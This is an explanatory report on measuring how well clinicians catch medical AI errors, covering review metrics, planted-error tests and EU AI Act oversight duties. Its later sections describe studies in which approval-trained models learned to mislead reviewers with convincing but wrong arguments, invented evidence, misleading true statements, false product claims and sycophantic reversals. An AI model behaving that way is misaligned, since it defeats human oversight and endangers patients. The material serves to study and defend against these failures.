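A hospital that has trained its experts or changed what they see still needs to find out whether they catch more of the AI's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and warns that adding a person does not guarantee this. To measure the effect, a hospital needs the AI's answer, the expert's final answer and the correct answer for each case. The expert's answer before seeing the AI's is also useful.

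### Four measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weight of advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) |
| Overturn rate | correct first answers changed to the AI's wrong answer ÷ correct first answers where the AI was wrong |
| Catch rate | wrong AI outputs that the expert corrects ÷ all wrong AI outputs |
| False override rate | correct AI outputs that the expert changes to something wrong ÷ all correct AI outputs |

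For numerical answers, weight of advice measures how far an expert moves from their first answer toward the advice. If an expert first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. It is below 0 if the expert moves away from the advice, above 1 if they overshoot it, and undefined if their first answer equals the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way toward an AI's cancer risk estimates. Neither figure is good or bad in itself, because moving from 40 to 50 brings the expert closer to the truth if it is 60 but further from it if it is 35.

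The other three measures depend on who was right. The overturn rate requires the expert's answer before seeing the AI's, so a hospital can calculate it only from an AI-second review or a separate unaided round. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting both the right answers that become wrong and the mistakes the AI helps fix. The catch rate and false override rate don't require a first answer, but they mix the AI's influence with the expert's own skill.

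### Pathologists before and after seeing the AI's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumor for a genetic test. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

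The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Their weight of advice, calculated using a version that always lies between 0 and 1, averaged 0.51, so on average they gave the AI's estimate about as much weight as their own earlier one.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumor cells, because one DNA test needs at least that share. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone followed the AI to a correct estimate. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error fell. For example, moving an estimate from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% reduces the error but doesn't change which side of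 25% the estimate falls on.

The 7% is a share of all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The overturn rate in the table above would be higher because it includes only cases where the expert was first right and the AI was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, for example, the rate would be 25%.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common; they occurred in 19 of 280 judgments in each condition. The final estimates in these cases were further from the truth under time pressure, off by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is shaky, because the errors varied so widely that a gap this large between two groups of 19 could easily be chance. The evidence is better that experts relied more on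 the AI when rushed. The average weight they gave it rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant.

The experts never did a second round without AI, so the AI may not have caused some of the reversals. A pathologist who judges by eye will often give a slightly different figure two weeks later. If she estimated 24% the first time and 27% the second, and the AI's estimate was wrong at 40%, the study would count her as misled even if she had ignored the AI. The same problem affects a more encouraging result. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognized good advice, but a fresh estimate also tends to improve on a bad first one, which could produce a similar difference in weights.

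### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. Experts with a catch rate of 35%, close to that of the physicians in Biro's study, would correct 17.5 of the 50 errors on average and leave 32.5. If their false override rate is 2%, they would also make 19 of the 950 correct outputs wrong. The total would be 51.5 errors, compared with 50 without review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if

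catch rate × error rate > false override rate × (1 − error rate).

The left side is the share of all outputs that the experts fix, and the right side is the share they change from right to wrong. With 5% of outputs wrong and a 2% false override rate, the catch rate has to exceed 38%. With 1% of outputs wrong, the catch rate would have to exceed 198%, which is impossible. Even experts who caught all ten errors in 1,000 outputs would introduce about 20 new ones.

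Some reviewers would exceed the 38% threshold. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published catch rates, including one from a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. At that rate, the 1,000 outputs would end up with about 44 errors, so review would help a little.

By the inequality, a given group of experts improves on an AI only if the AI's error rate exceeds the experts' false override rate divided by the sum of their catch rate and false override rate. For the experts in the example, that threshold is 5.4%. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography study had a catch rate of 19.8% and a false override rate of 20.3%, so their review would have helped only if the AI were wrong more than half the time.

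*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers with an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third and none of the last. On the first ten, participants scored 81%, when accepting every AI answer would have scored 90%. Only one of those ten AI answers was wrong, so participants must have changed at least 9% of the right ones.

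In the last block, the AI was wrong on every recording, so the participants' score of 58% was also their catch rate. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have caught 50% of the errors. Recording an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. The AI-second group, which did this, caught 52%, and the AI-first group caught 65%.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: experts with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than experts without it. In the last three blocks, the participants met the first standard but not the second. The inequality covers only the first comparison, which a hospital needs to decide whether to keep expert review. The hospital also needs the second comparison to decide whether to keep the AI.

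### What the sum leaves out

The inequality weights every error equally. With 1% of outputs wrong and a catch rate of 35%, the experts fix 3.5 errors per 1,000 outputs and add 19.8. Their review could still reduce total harm if the errors they fix are, on average, more than 5.7 times as harmful as the ones they add, as when an expert stops a fatal overdose but puts the wrong date on a few notes.

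Reviewers don't necessarily concentrate on the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervised an algorithm that predicted others' performance as a percentile rank. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of its predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. Their adjustments to the worst predictions were also smaller (9.6 points compared with 11.3). A clinician might react more strongly to an absurd dose than these participants did to a bad prediction, but a hospital should check by reporting the catch rate separately for dangerous errors.

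The sum also leaves out the time that review takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to repair it, while an error that slips through loses 600 minutes later. In the first minute of checking a faulty draft, the worker has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding the error and saving 590 minutes, an expected saving of about 118 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average only if more than about one draft in 118 (0.85%) is faulty. The worker in the model never spoils a correct draft, so the threshold would be higher for real reviewers, who sometimes do.

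The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce. Even if better screening halves the error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Edit rates and confidence

The edit rate is easy to measure because hospitals can count edits without knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't distinguish corrections from new errors. In the first example, the experts changed 36.5 of the 1,000 outputs, correcting 17.5 errors and introducing 19, which left 51.5 errors. A second team that corrected 36.5 of the original 50 errors and introduced none would have the same edit rate but leave 13.5 errors. The rising acceptance of drafts in Hong's study is ambiguous for the same reason.

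*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends logging every override with the reviewer's reasons. An independent expert can then check the log for false overrides, where the reviewer was wrong to change the recommendation. However, the log does not record errors that reviewers failed to notice.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they catch errors. Rosbach's experts rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5 when working alone and 3.6 with the AI, and the more confident they felt with it, the more they relied on it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people checking an AI agent's work find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

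As Schlicker's AI deteriorated, participants in the AI-second group became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

### Rare errors

The inequality uses a fixed catch rate, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

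Adding reviewers does not always reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed students' classifications of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Voting amplifies the majority's tendency, so if the average person is more likely than not to miss a target, a larger group will miss it more often.

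Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the effect among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work were visible enough for all six to find in the laboratory.

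False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%). This could be chance, but it fits the idea that rarity makes people less willing to call something suspicious. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

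An AI's mistakes are often rarer than the disease it is used to detect. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses a fifth of those cancers, a radiologist will see such a miss about once in 830 mammograms. AI errors were far more frequent in most studies in which experts missed a large share of them, so those studies may overstate how often experts catch errors in routine work.

Reviewers can also be sensible to check a better AI less. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate checks less as the AI improves. The share of all drafts with uncaught errors stays the same until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

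Most of the evidence on rarity comes from experiments that varied how common the target was. A direct test would keep the disease rate fixed and vary only how often the AI is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues changed the AI's accuracy, but always from good to bad, and never above 90%.

### Planting errors

A hospital can measure how well its experts catch errors by planting some in AI output and counting how many they correct. Airports do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that airport screening software projects images of guns or explosives into passengers' bags, and that screeners who miss too many in a month have to retrain. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for testing human reviewers.

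Evans and colleagues' procedure is a good model for hospitals. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. The researchers gave each test mammogram a fictitious name and number and kept the results out of official records. The software revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported recognizing one beforehand. A hospital could do the same with patient messages. Testing visit notes would require scripted visits with actors, because a doctor would know if a visit had never happened.

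The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones in kind, severity and frequency, so the hospital first needs an independent audit of its AI's output. Omissions are harder to plant than invented findings. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a consultation note, and 44% of the attempts failed the team's checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, points out that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. A fair test of omissions therefore has to give experts the original scan, chart or recording, and no more time than they usually have.

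Planted errors may differ from real ones. Fox and colleagues built an automated checker that flagged 25% of notes with a planted omission and 3% of clean notes. With the same settings, it flagged 52% of notes from commercial AI scribes that had a real omission and 22% of those in which the researchers had found no errors. Human reviewers may not respond as the software did, but a hospital should compare its results from planted errors with an audit of signed work where it can.

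The test also needs an unaided baseline. The hospital can prepare three versions of each case and randomly assign them to different experts. The version with a wrong AI output gives the catch rate, the one with a correct output gives the false override rate, and the one with no output gives the baseline. Without a baseline, as in Dratsch's study, the hospital could not tell errors that the AI caused from ones its experts would have made anyway.

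Small tests are nearly useless for deciding whether review helps. If experts catch 7 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is roughly 18% to 57%, and the 38% threshold from the earlier example is well inside it. Catching 70 of 200 narrows the interval to 29–42%, which still includes 38%. Both intervals assume independent readings. Repeated readings by the same few experts provide less information, so the true intervals are wider.

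The false override rate is an even bigger problem because small changes in it greatly change the catch rate needed for review to help. If experts wrongly change 4 of 200 correct outputs, the confidence interval for the false override rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. With 5% of outputs wrong, the catch rate needed could then be anywhere from 15% to 96%. A hospital can estimate the false override rate from everyday work. Every false override is an edit, so independent experts need to judge only the outputs that reviewers changed, without knowing which version came from the AI. The hospital can then use planted cases mainly to measure the catch rate.

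The test is slow when errors are as rare as they are in real work. At an error rate of 5%, experts have to review 4,000 outputs to encounter 200 errors. Evans and colleagues kept test cases rare by spreading them over 14 radiologists and nine months, so each radiologist saw about eight. That was enough to assess the practice as a whole but not any one radiologist.

A hospital that wants to stop reviewing altogether needs to test the AI's own error rate instead. As a rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below a given limit if it carefully checks a number of outputs equal to about three divided by that limit and finds no errors. For Lijo's limit of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts.

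Planting errors more often would speed up the test, but it would also change how well doctors catch errors, which is what the hospital is measuring. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls. Ts appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and adding 50 test displays that each contained a T raised the overall share to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the test displays. Doctors who often see planted dosing errors might get better at spotting wrong doses but not at noticing missing allergies.

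It is less clear whether planting errors frequently is a worthwhile way to keep experts alert. Epping and colleagues tried it on a commercial platform where people label medical images. One in five of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer in the ordinary images, but their errors shifted toward false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets had the same two effects. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated screening with added test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image. If the AI is usually right, even a small rise in false overrides could cancel the gain, so a hospital that plants errors has to track the rates of both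 missed errors and false overrides.

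## When the AI under review also prepares the review

A hospital that plants errors in AI output to test its reviewers usually models them on mistakes the AI has already made. Reviewers will catch later mistakes at the same rate as the planted ones only if the later mistakes are about as easy to notice. That assumption is less safe when the AI also prepares the material its reviewers see, particularly if its developers have trained it to win people's approval.

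### The argument in steps

The concern rests on six steps. Some have direct evidence behind them and others are inferences.

1. In the clinical studies, either the AI made its errors by accident or researchers planted them. Nothing had selected those errors for getting past the AI's reviewers. (Shown by the studies' designs.)
2. An AI that writes the answer, fills in the form, orders the options and supplies the reasons also determines what the expert meets first. (Shown, since such systems exist.)
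3. What experts meet first influences their judgment. (Shown, though the size of the effect varies widely.)
4. Developers who train an AI on people's approval reward the errors that people fail to notice along with the correct answers. (This follows from how the training works, but the evidence of its effects is limited and partly disputed.)
5. The AI can therefore come to present its errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them, even if everything it states around the error is true. (Inferred.)
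6. Catch rates measured on accidental errors may therefore overstate what review achieves with such an AI. (Inferred.)

Planted errors aren't always easier to catch than natural ones. Qazi's team wanted its errors to be subtle, and Pesapane's altered grades were off by only one category. So a hospital's first test could underestimate how well its reviewers catch natural errors. The argument is about what happens to the AI's errors as training continues.

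The AI's errors can shift in this way even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose a drafting model makes 50 dosing errors and 50 omissions a month, and reviewers catch 80% of the dosing errors and 20% of the omissions, which is half of all errors. Developers then train the model on which drafts the reviewers approved. Reviewers rejected most of the dosing errors and approved most of the omissions, so dosing errors fall to 10 a month while omissions stay at 50. Reviewers are as careful as before, but they now catch only 8 dosing errors and 10 omissions, or 30% of all errors.

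Patients are still slightly better off in this example, because 42 errors reach them instead of 50. They would be worse off if the training also encouraged omissions, perhaps because reviewers approve short, confident drafts more often than ones that mention doubtful findings. With 10 dosing errors and 90 omissions, the reviewers would catch 26 errors and miss 74. A test that still used the original mix of planted errors would show a catch rate of 50% in both cases.

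A draft can mislead without containing a false sentence, either by omitting facts or by the order in which it presents them. Suppose a patient with chest pain lifted heavy boxes yesterday and had a brother who died of a heart attack at 42. A note that opens with the boxes and mentions the brother only at the end, under family history, is accurate, but a reviewer who reads it is likely to think first of a strained muscle.

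### Physicians who review an AI's whole consultation

Google has tested a system that prepares nearly everything its reviewer sees. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025), an AI called g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients by text chat. It was instructed not to give them a diagnosis. It then wrote a clinical note with its diagnoses and plan, and drafted a message explaining them to the patient. An experienced primary care physician read the note beside the full transcript, edited whatever they wanted, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

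One group of early-career physicians and another of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the AI on the same 60 scenarios. The reviewing physicians didn't know whether a person or the AI had prepared each case.

The reviewers accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When people had prepared the case, the edits helped more often, in 16.7% to 20% of scenarios.

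This is weak evidence that the review did harm. Vedadi and colleagues point out that almost any change will tend to worsen a draft that happens to be unusually good, and the AI's drafts were good. An automated grader judged the AI's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% and 53.3% for the two human groups. The reviewing physicians had no special training in the task. They may also have been editing for purposes that the graders didn't share, such as billing, or adding precautions that barely counted on the grading scale.

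The study is better evidence that approval is a poor indicator of whether a review added anything. The independent physicians thought the reviewers had failed to edit the AI's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

An AI can write a note whose reasoning supports its own mistake. In one case, the AI left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found the reasoning consistent. The reviewer could catch the omission by checking the transcript beside the note, and interviews and examples from the study suggest that physicians did generally correct details the AI had got wrong.

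A transcript doesn't contain answers to questions the AI never asked, however. On average, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, which was more than either human group, and a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them. But an AI that conducts the interview influences the evidence as well as the summary, and a reviewer who can't contact the patient can't get the missing answers. Several reviewers complained that the system gave them too few ways to do so.

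No reviewers diagnosed the cases from the transcript alone, so the study has no unaided baseline. Its main results measure average quality, not the share of the AI's wrong diagnoses that physicians caught. Vedadi and colleagues also don't describe training g-AMIE on its reviewers' approval, so the study can't test whether such training makes errors harder to notice.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well models answer health questions, produced a similar result. Physicians improved on answers from older models but not on those from newer ones. The newer answers may have had few faults left to fix, or their remaining faults may have been harder to see. An average score can't distinguish between these explanations, although only the second would be a reason to worry about review.

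### When reviewed labels become the answer key

An AI's influence on its reviewers can also distort later measurements of the AI. People who label data increasingly start from an AI's suggestions, and developers use the finished labels to train and grade models.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as text, with or without a note that they came from an AI, or found those labels already highlighted in the form. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

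Without suggestions, the majority applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they applied 81% to 87%, depending on the display. All five people applied 38% of GPT-4's labels when the form had highlighted them, compared with 8% without suggestions. The workers were no faster with the AI's help, but they felt more confident.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were the same both times, so the score rose only because people's labels were closer to those answers after they had seen the suggestions.

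The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an expert rechecked cases where people and a language model had disagreed about labels. In those cases, the original annotators had found only about half of the examples of many labels, and the model had found some that they missed. GPT-4 may likewise have reminded Schroeder's workers of themes that were really there. But GPT-4's score can't establish this, because the researchers graded it against answers it had helped to write.

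The suggestions also changed how the community appeared in the data. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels found 19 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while unaided workers found four.

How much an AI appears to help can depend on the labels used to score its users. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with and without an AI. The X-rays and the AI's training data came from the same public collection. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI when scored against the collection's labels. Three doctors (one board-certified radiologist and two residents) then gave the X-rays new grades and judged 23 too uncertain to classify. Accuracy on the other 27 rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the doctors' grades, and that increase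 could have been chance.

A student who accepted the AI's mistake would have scored a point if the public label contained the same mistake. That may partly explain the lost benefit, but a real benefit is also harder to detect in 27 images than in 50. The three doctors often disagreed before they settled on joint grades, so their labels are not clearly better than the public ones.

A hospital creates the same problem when it grades its AI against signed reports that began as the AI's drafts. If the vendor trains its next model on those reports, the model will also learn any errors the radiologists missed.

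*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a fairly cheap safeguard. It compares a small set of image labels from people who saw no suggestions with labels from people who saw a proposed category. How much the proposal influenced people depended on how ambiguous the object was, and a statistical correction reduced this influence by up to about half. A hospital that already has radiologists read a sample of scans without AI drafts could use those readings to measure how far its signed reports lean toward the AI's drafts.

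### Training on approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A wrong answer that raters like can score as well as a right one.

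Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarized in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the model encouraging a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. People can easily recognize flattery like that and complain about it, but a developer would have less warning of errors that people don't notice and so don't report.

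Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models to win human approval makes their errors harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often people accepted wrong outputs only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong.

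| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the few tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

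In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training. Wen's code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and switched to a newer model in one of the three settings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate.

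They did not repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors were easier or harder to catch. They also consider the general risk plausible. Their work narrows Wen's result to the finding that people accepted more errors after approval training that gave the model little chance to learn the right answers.

That does not closely match how a careful developer trains a model, but it somewhat resembles a busy clinic. A doctor who signs a visit note from a hazy memory is also approving what sounds right. A vendor that trained its model on such signatures would reward plausibility, much as Wen's reward model did. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its answers were correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. A vendor could therefore reduce the risk by training on cases that independent experts have checked.

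The closest evidence on "paltering", or misleading people with true statements, comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A seller palters, for example, by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risk. The researchers used small models as shopping assistants and trained them to satisfy users immediately. After the training, the models paltered more often, and the estimated harm of paltering to shoppers' choices nearly doubled.

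Plain falsehoods also became more common after training. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, the assistants claimed it had the feature 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%. When they had no information about the feature, they claimed the product had it 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Like Wen's models, the assistants misled people most when they had no facts to report.

The shoppers could see only a product's price, whereas a physician can usually check an AI's claim against the chart. The models were also far weaker than current ones. So the figures can't be used to predict how often a clinical AI would mislead an expert. They do show that training models for user satisfaction can increase true but misleading statements.

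None of these experiments tracked where in a form or document an AI's errors appeared, or whether they moved during training. To test this, researchers would need versions of a model from before and after approval training, and independent experts to find each version's errors. Similar reviewers would then check the work of both versions. If they caught fewer errors from the trained version, researchers could show the same errors again in a fixed, neutral format to measure how much the presentation had contributed.

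### How far the replies go

Better models make fewer mistakes, and this can outweigh a fall in the catch rate. If an AI's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, fewer errors reach patients with no review at all than when reviewers caught 35% of them. This is the strongest reply as far as total harm goes. But the hospital then depends on the AI's accuracy rather than on its reviewers, so it needs a measure of accuracy that the AI hasn't influenced. Schroeder's inflated scores show why it can't use cases that people approved with the AI's answer in view.

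The hospital or another company can also design the screen, so that the AI doesn't control the order of the fields or when its answer appears. *WhoSaidIt* hid the model's labels until annotators had recorded their own. Google's team designed its reviewing screen with ten physicians and put the transcript next to the note. Both choices limit the AI's influence over what the expert sees first. But the AI still selects the facts and wording within each fixed field, and g-AMIE also selected the questions.

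Human designers can also make reviewing worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more errors than those who only had to mark the mistake. The pooled studies of defaults had found no measurable effect of effort, but here a little extra typing discouraged corrections. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. A hospital that wants errors reported should let its experts flag them with one click and have someone else fix them if necessary.

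Other models can check the AI's work and have time to read every line of a long record, but there is little evidence that they catch misleading output. The language model Liang and colleagues used to identify paltering and similar tactics matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. It matched them every time when at least 80% of the judges agreed, so it was least reliable where people also struggled. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested AI-assisted checking on subtle, misleading errors.

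They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognized faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did little better than guessing on faulty programs from Wen's own model, whose errors had arisen in training rather than by design. Given the problems with that training, however, many of those programs may have been ordinary failures, with nothing unusual inside the model for the detector to find.

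Asking the AI to reconsider is a poor check. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may give way when a person challenges it, even if the person is wrong. If a reviewer questions a correct diagnosis and the model changes its answer, the reviewer can't tell whether the model has found a mistake or is just agreeing.

Another reply is that experts often trust AI too little, so overly persuasive AI seems a smaller problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Warren's arbiters and the readers in Aachen also discarded many correct AI answers. For reviewers like these, an AI that presented its answers more persuasively could prevent more errors than it caused, as long as it was usually right.

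Low average trust doesn't protect reviewers from particular errors, though. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions and still accepted most of the wrong ones. Approval training would also tend to reduce reviewers' distrust of right and wrong answers alike, since both earn the same reward when approved. But in Beck's experiment, people who were wary of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They were online workers checking numbers in a table, so the result is only a modest reason to include some skeptics among a hospital's reviewers.

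### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the output too much, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

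Lyell's students showed that awareness is a weak safeguard. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider could supply a warning and an override button without measuring whether reviewers correct anything. But the article's use of the word "effectively" gives a regulator or buyer grounds to ask for that measurement.

The article also leaves much of the design to the provider, which either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the hospital to carry out. The company that trained the AI may therefore also design the screen doctors use to check it. The law doesn't forbid this, but the arrangement weakens the reply that someone else can build the interface.

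None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Much diagnostic software would probably come under the later date.

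Until then, European hospitals must get much of this protection through their own purchasing. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, advises testing an AI's accuracy on the patients it will serve before introducing it, and monitoring it afterwards. A hospital could also ask the vendor whether clinicians' approvals and edits are used to train the model. If they are, the hospital should repeat its planted-error test after each major update, using errors from a fresh independent audit, because the old set may no longer resemble the mistakes its reviewers must catch.
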